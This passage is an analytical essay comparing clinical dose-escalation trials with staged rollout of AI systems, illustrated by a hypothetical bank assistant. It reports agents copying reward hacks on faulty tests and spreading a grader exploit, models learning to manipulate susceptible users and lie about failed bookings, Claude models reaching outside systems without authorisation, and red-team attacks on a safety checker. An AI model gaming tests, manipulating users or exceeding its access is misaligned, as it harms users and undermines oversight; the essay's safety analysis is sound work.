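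Even when results are good, discounting keeps the weighted total at or below 800 customers however many versions the bank tests, so the bank can't build up strong evidence about uncommon harms. Discounting less after a small update would raise this limit but could hide new harms. For example, if the assistant does the same thing in 98% of conversations, the bank might give old results a weight of 98%, but any new harm will be in the other 2%, where the old results don't apply.

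It makes more sense to separate the conversations where the assistant's answer has changed from those where it hasn't, because the old results apply only to the unchanged ones. A group of 400 live customers would include only about eight changed answers. The bank's comparison on recorded questions would find about 200 in 10,000, and staff can read all of them before the release, though they would still miss harm that depends on how customers react.

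### Agents that copy each other

The arithmetic of the 3+3 rule multiplies the patients' probabilities together, which works because one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause the next patient's. AI agents often share notes, code and memory, so one agent's actions can change what the others do.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

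Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, since some agents in a separate experiment cheated after only watching honest teammates fail. Experiments that changed only the record provide better evidence of copying. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

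Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied a cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A developer who swaps one model for another can't assume that earlier results about contagion still apply, because the new model may copy cheats more or less readily than the old one.

Copying between agents can also be very fast. Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the agents had used it to pass off false solutions to the other 34, so an hourly check could have missed all of this. It isn't always clear how much of such behaviour is contagion. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident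 where agents exchanged exploits on a message board, and points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Statisticians have a standard correction for results that come in clusters. If n agents work in teams of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same team, then

effective number of agents = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

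With 1,000 agents in teams of 20 and a within-team correlation of 0.3, the trial gives about as much information as one with 150 independent agents. If everything one agent does reaches all the others, the developer has in effect tested one team once. The cohort should therefore be a team, and the first few teams should have no contact with each other.

Vaid also tested ways to stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Replacing the agent also helped. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation. When a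 new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

Suppose one copy of the bank's assistant learns that telling customers not to worry closes cases faster, and saves this as a tip in notes that all the copies read. Restoring last week's model won't remove the tip, so to step down, the bank has to restore last week's notes too.

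### A safe average and an unsafe minority

A trial can settle on a dose that suits most patients but harms the sensitive ones, and the bank's 1% limit has the same weakness. If 2% of customers act on any reassurance from the assistant, and 30% of those customers are harmed but nobody else is, the overall rate of harm is 0.6%, which is within the limit.

Unlike a drug, a language model can learn to target susceptible users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful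 behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change.

The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety training improved the models' test results but removed little of the harm. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In a travel-booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

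Those users were simulated, and the models are now very old. Since then, GPT-4o's flattery has shown that ratings from real users can help make a widely used model behave badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations for signs that an assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave conversations with these signs a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was also above average where people appeared to have taken on false beliefs, but well below average where the assistant had apparently distorted their value judgements or actions, so users may object once they notice the damage. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The study shows that ratings can reward the kind of behaviour that would harm susceptible people, but not that a deployed model has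 learned to target them.

A designer can set a separate limit for each group, as SAFE-T does for groups of patients. *SDF-Bayes* also allows for mixed groups. But it is difficult to find enough people. To follow 300 susceptible customers, the bank would have to enrol about 15,000 at random. It could instead recruit susceptible people from debt advice services, or simulate them. It should also keep any record of who is susceptible away from the assistant, although the models that Williams and colleagues studied worked this out from context. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, since general tests missed the problem.

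### Harm too rare to count

Dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) are common enough that investigators can learn a lot about their frequency from a few dozen patients. Some harms from AI systems would be unacceptable even once in a million uses, so developers can't rely on counting them to decide whether to expand a system's use.

If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so

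upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

To show that a rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million interactions without an event. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. A company that updates its model every five hours would need about 170 interactions a second to test each version this thoroughly, and those interactions would have to be independent and typical of later use.

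The bigger problem is that the test exposes people to the harm. If the true rate is one in 100,000, three million interactions will include about 30 catastrophes. An algorithm that learns a limit by violating it has to cause some violations, so a developer who can't accept even one shouldn't let the system explore in that direction.

Averages are also misleading for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million. But all four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents,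 or about one per 47,000. The risk depended almost entirely on the situation, and a developer who had sampled ordinary transcripts at random would have found nothing.

Such harms call for bans, or for limits on what the system can do. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of actions that its checker should never approve, including sending a user's code or secrets elsewhere. This helps only if the checker recognises the action, so removing the system's ability to take it is more reliable. If the bank's assistant has no access to the system that closes accounts, it can't close one by mistake, however many updates it has had. The bank's cap of 50 euros per refund also needs a limit on the number of refunds per day. With at most 100, the bank can lose no more than 5,000 euros a day on refunds, and it can calculate that maximum without observing any harm.

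Developers still have to check that the limits exist. In the four incidents, the test instructions given to Claude described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because someone had misconfigured them. Trying to reach an outside website before each test would probably have revealed the error.

### Systems and users that react to the test

A drug acts the same way inside a trial as outside it, although patients may respond to being in a trial, which is one reason for giving some of them a placebo. A language model, however, can detect cues that it is being tested, and its behaviour can depend on them. An evaluation can miss behaviour that depends on cues in the conversation, even when there is no intention to deceive. Williams and colleagues' models behaved badly only when a conversation contained signs of a susceptible user, and the standard tests contained no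 such signs.

Hidden tests partly solve this problem. Before the change to auto mode, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker with dangerous actions placed in real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Because the second set was secret, the improvement can't have come from fitting the checker to those attacks. A developer can also compare test results with a random sample of live conversations, since a gap between the two is a warning.

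In online learning, users can also interfere with the system, because their reactions help shape it for everyone. A trial patient might hide a symptom but can't change the drug that the next patient gets. Williams and colleagues note that some people may deliberately reward harmful answers, and that feedback could teach a model to behave badly only with users who have a particular profile.

Limiting each person's influence reduces the effect of hostile ratings. Suppose 5,000 customers each rate one answer, and 50 hostile accounts each rate 100. The hostile accounts supply half of all the ratings. If the bank counts only one rating per account, their share falls to about 1%. The attackers could open more accounts, though a bank that verifies its customers' identities is better protected against this than most websites.

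Screening the data is another sensible step, but developers also have to test the trained model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still leave a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions.

### People who never agreed to take part

Before someone joins a drug trial, the investigators must explain the risks and get the person's consent, and participants can leave at any time. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before the first dose. Many trials also have a committee that reviews the results as they arrive. Kovačević and colleagues describe experts who review the model's recommendation and its toxicity estimates before deciding on the next dose. These protections can fail. In Rennes, nobody told the other volunteers that one of them was in hospital,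 but this broke an existing rule, and an official inquiry followed.

AI companies usually notify users of a change without asking for their consent. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, people on its individual and team plans who hadn't chosen a setting saw a message in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode, though they could switch back. The company's study of flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, but the company gave users only a notice when it changed how much an agent could do on their computers without asking. The change may well have made those users safer, but a doctor who believed a new treatment would make patients safer would still need their consent.

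Academic researchers can face ethical objections to an experiment that a company could run as an ordinary product update. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because an experiment on real ones might have raised ethical problems, and they point out that companies already retrain models on feedback from real users.

In a cancer trial, the person who takes the risk has nearly always signed a consent form. With an AI system, some of the people at risk are not users and have not agreed to take part. For example, the organisations whose systems Claude entered during security tests had no part in those tests, and Anthropic could only notify them afterwards.

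Outside review of AI developers is much weaker than in medicine. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and they didn't change their conclusions. Under terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026, METR staff get far more access, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. This is an improvement, but the reviewers still can't halt a release, whereas in medicine an ethics committee can withdraw its approval and a regulator can stop a trial.

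The bank could copy the parts of the medical system that matter most. An outside panel could approve the definition of a harm event and the budget before the first customer takes part. It could also see every result when the bank does and have the power to return all customers to staff. For experiments that could cost someone money, the bank can ask whether the customer would like an answer from the assistant or from a person. Full consent forms for every small update would be absurd, and people would click through them as they do with permission requests.

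Asking customers whether they want to use the assistant weakens the evidence, because those who agree differ from those who decline. If 30% choose a person instead, and they are the customers most likely to misunderstand written advice, good results among the other 70% wouldn't justify moving everyone to the assistant.
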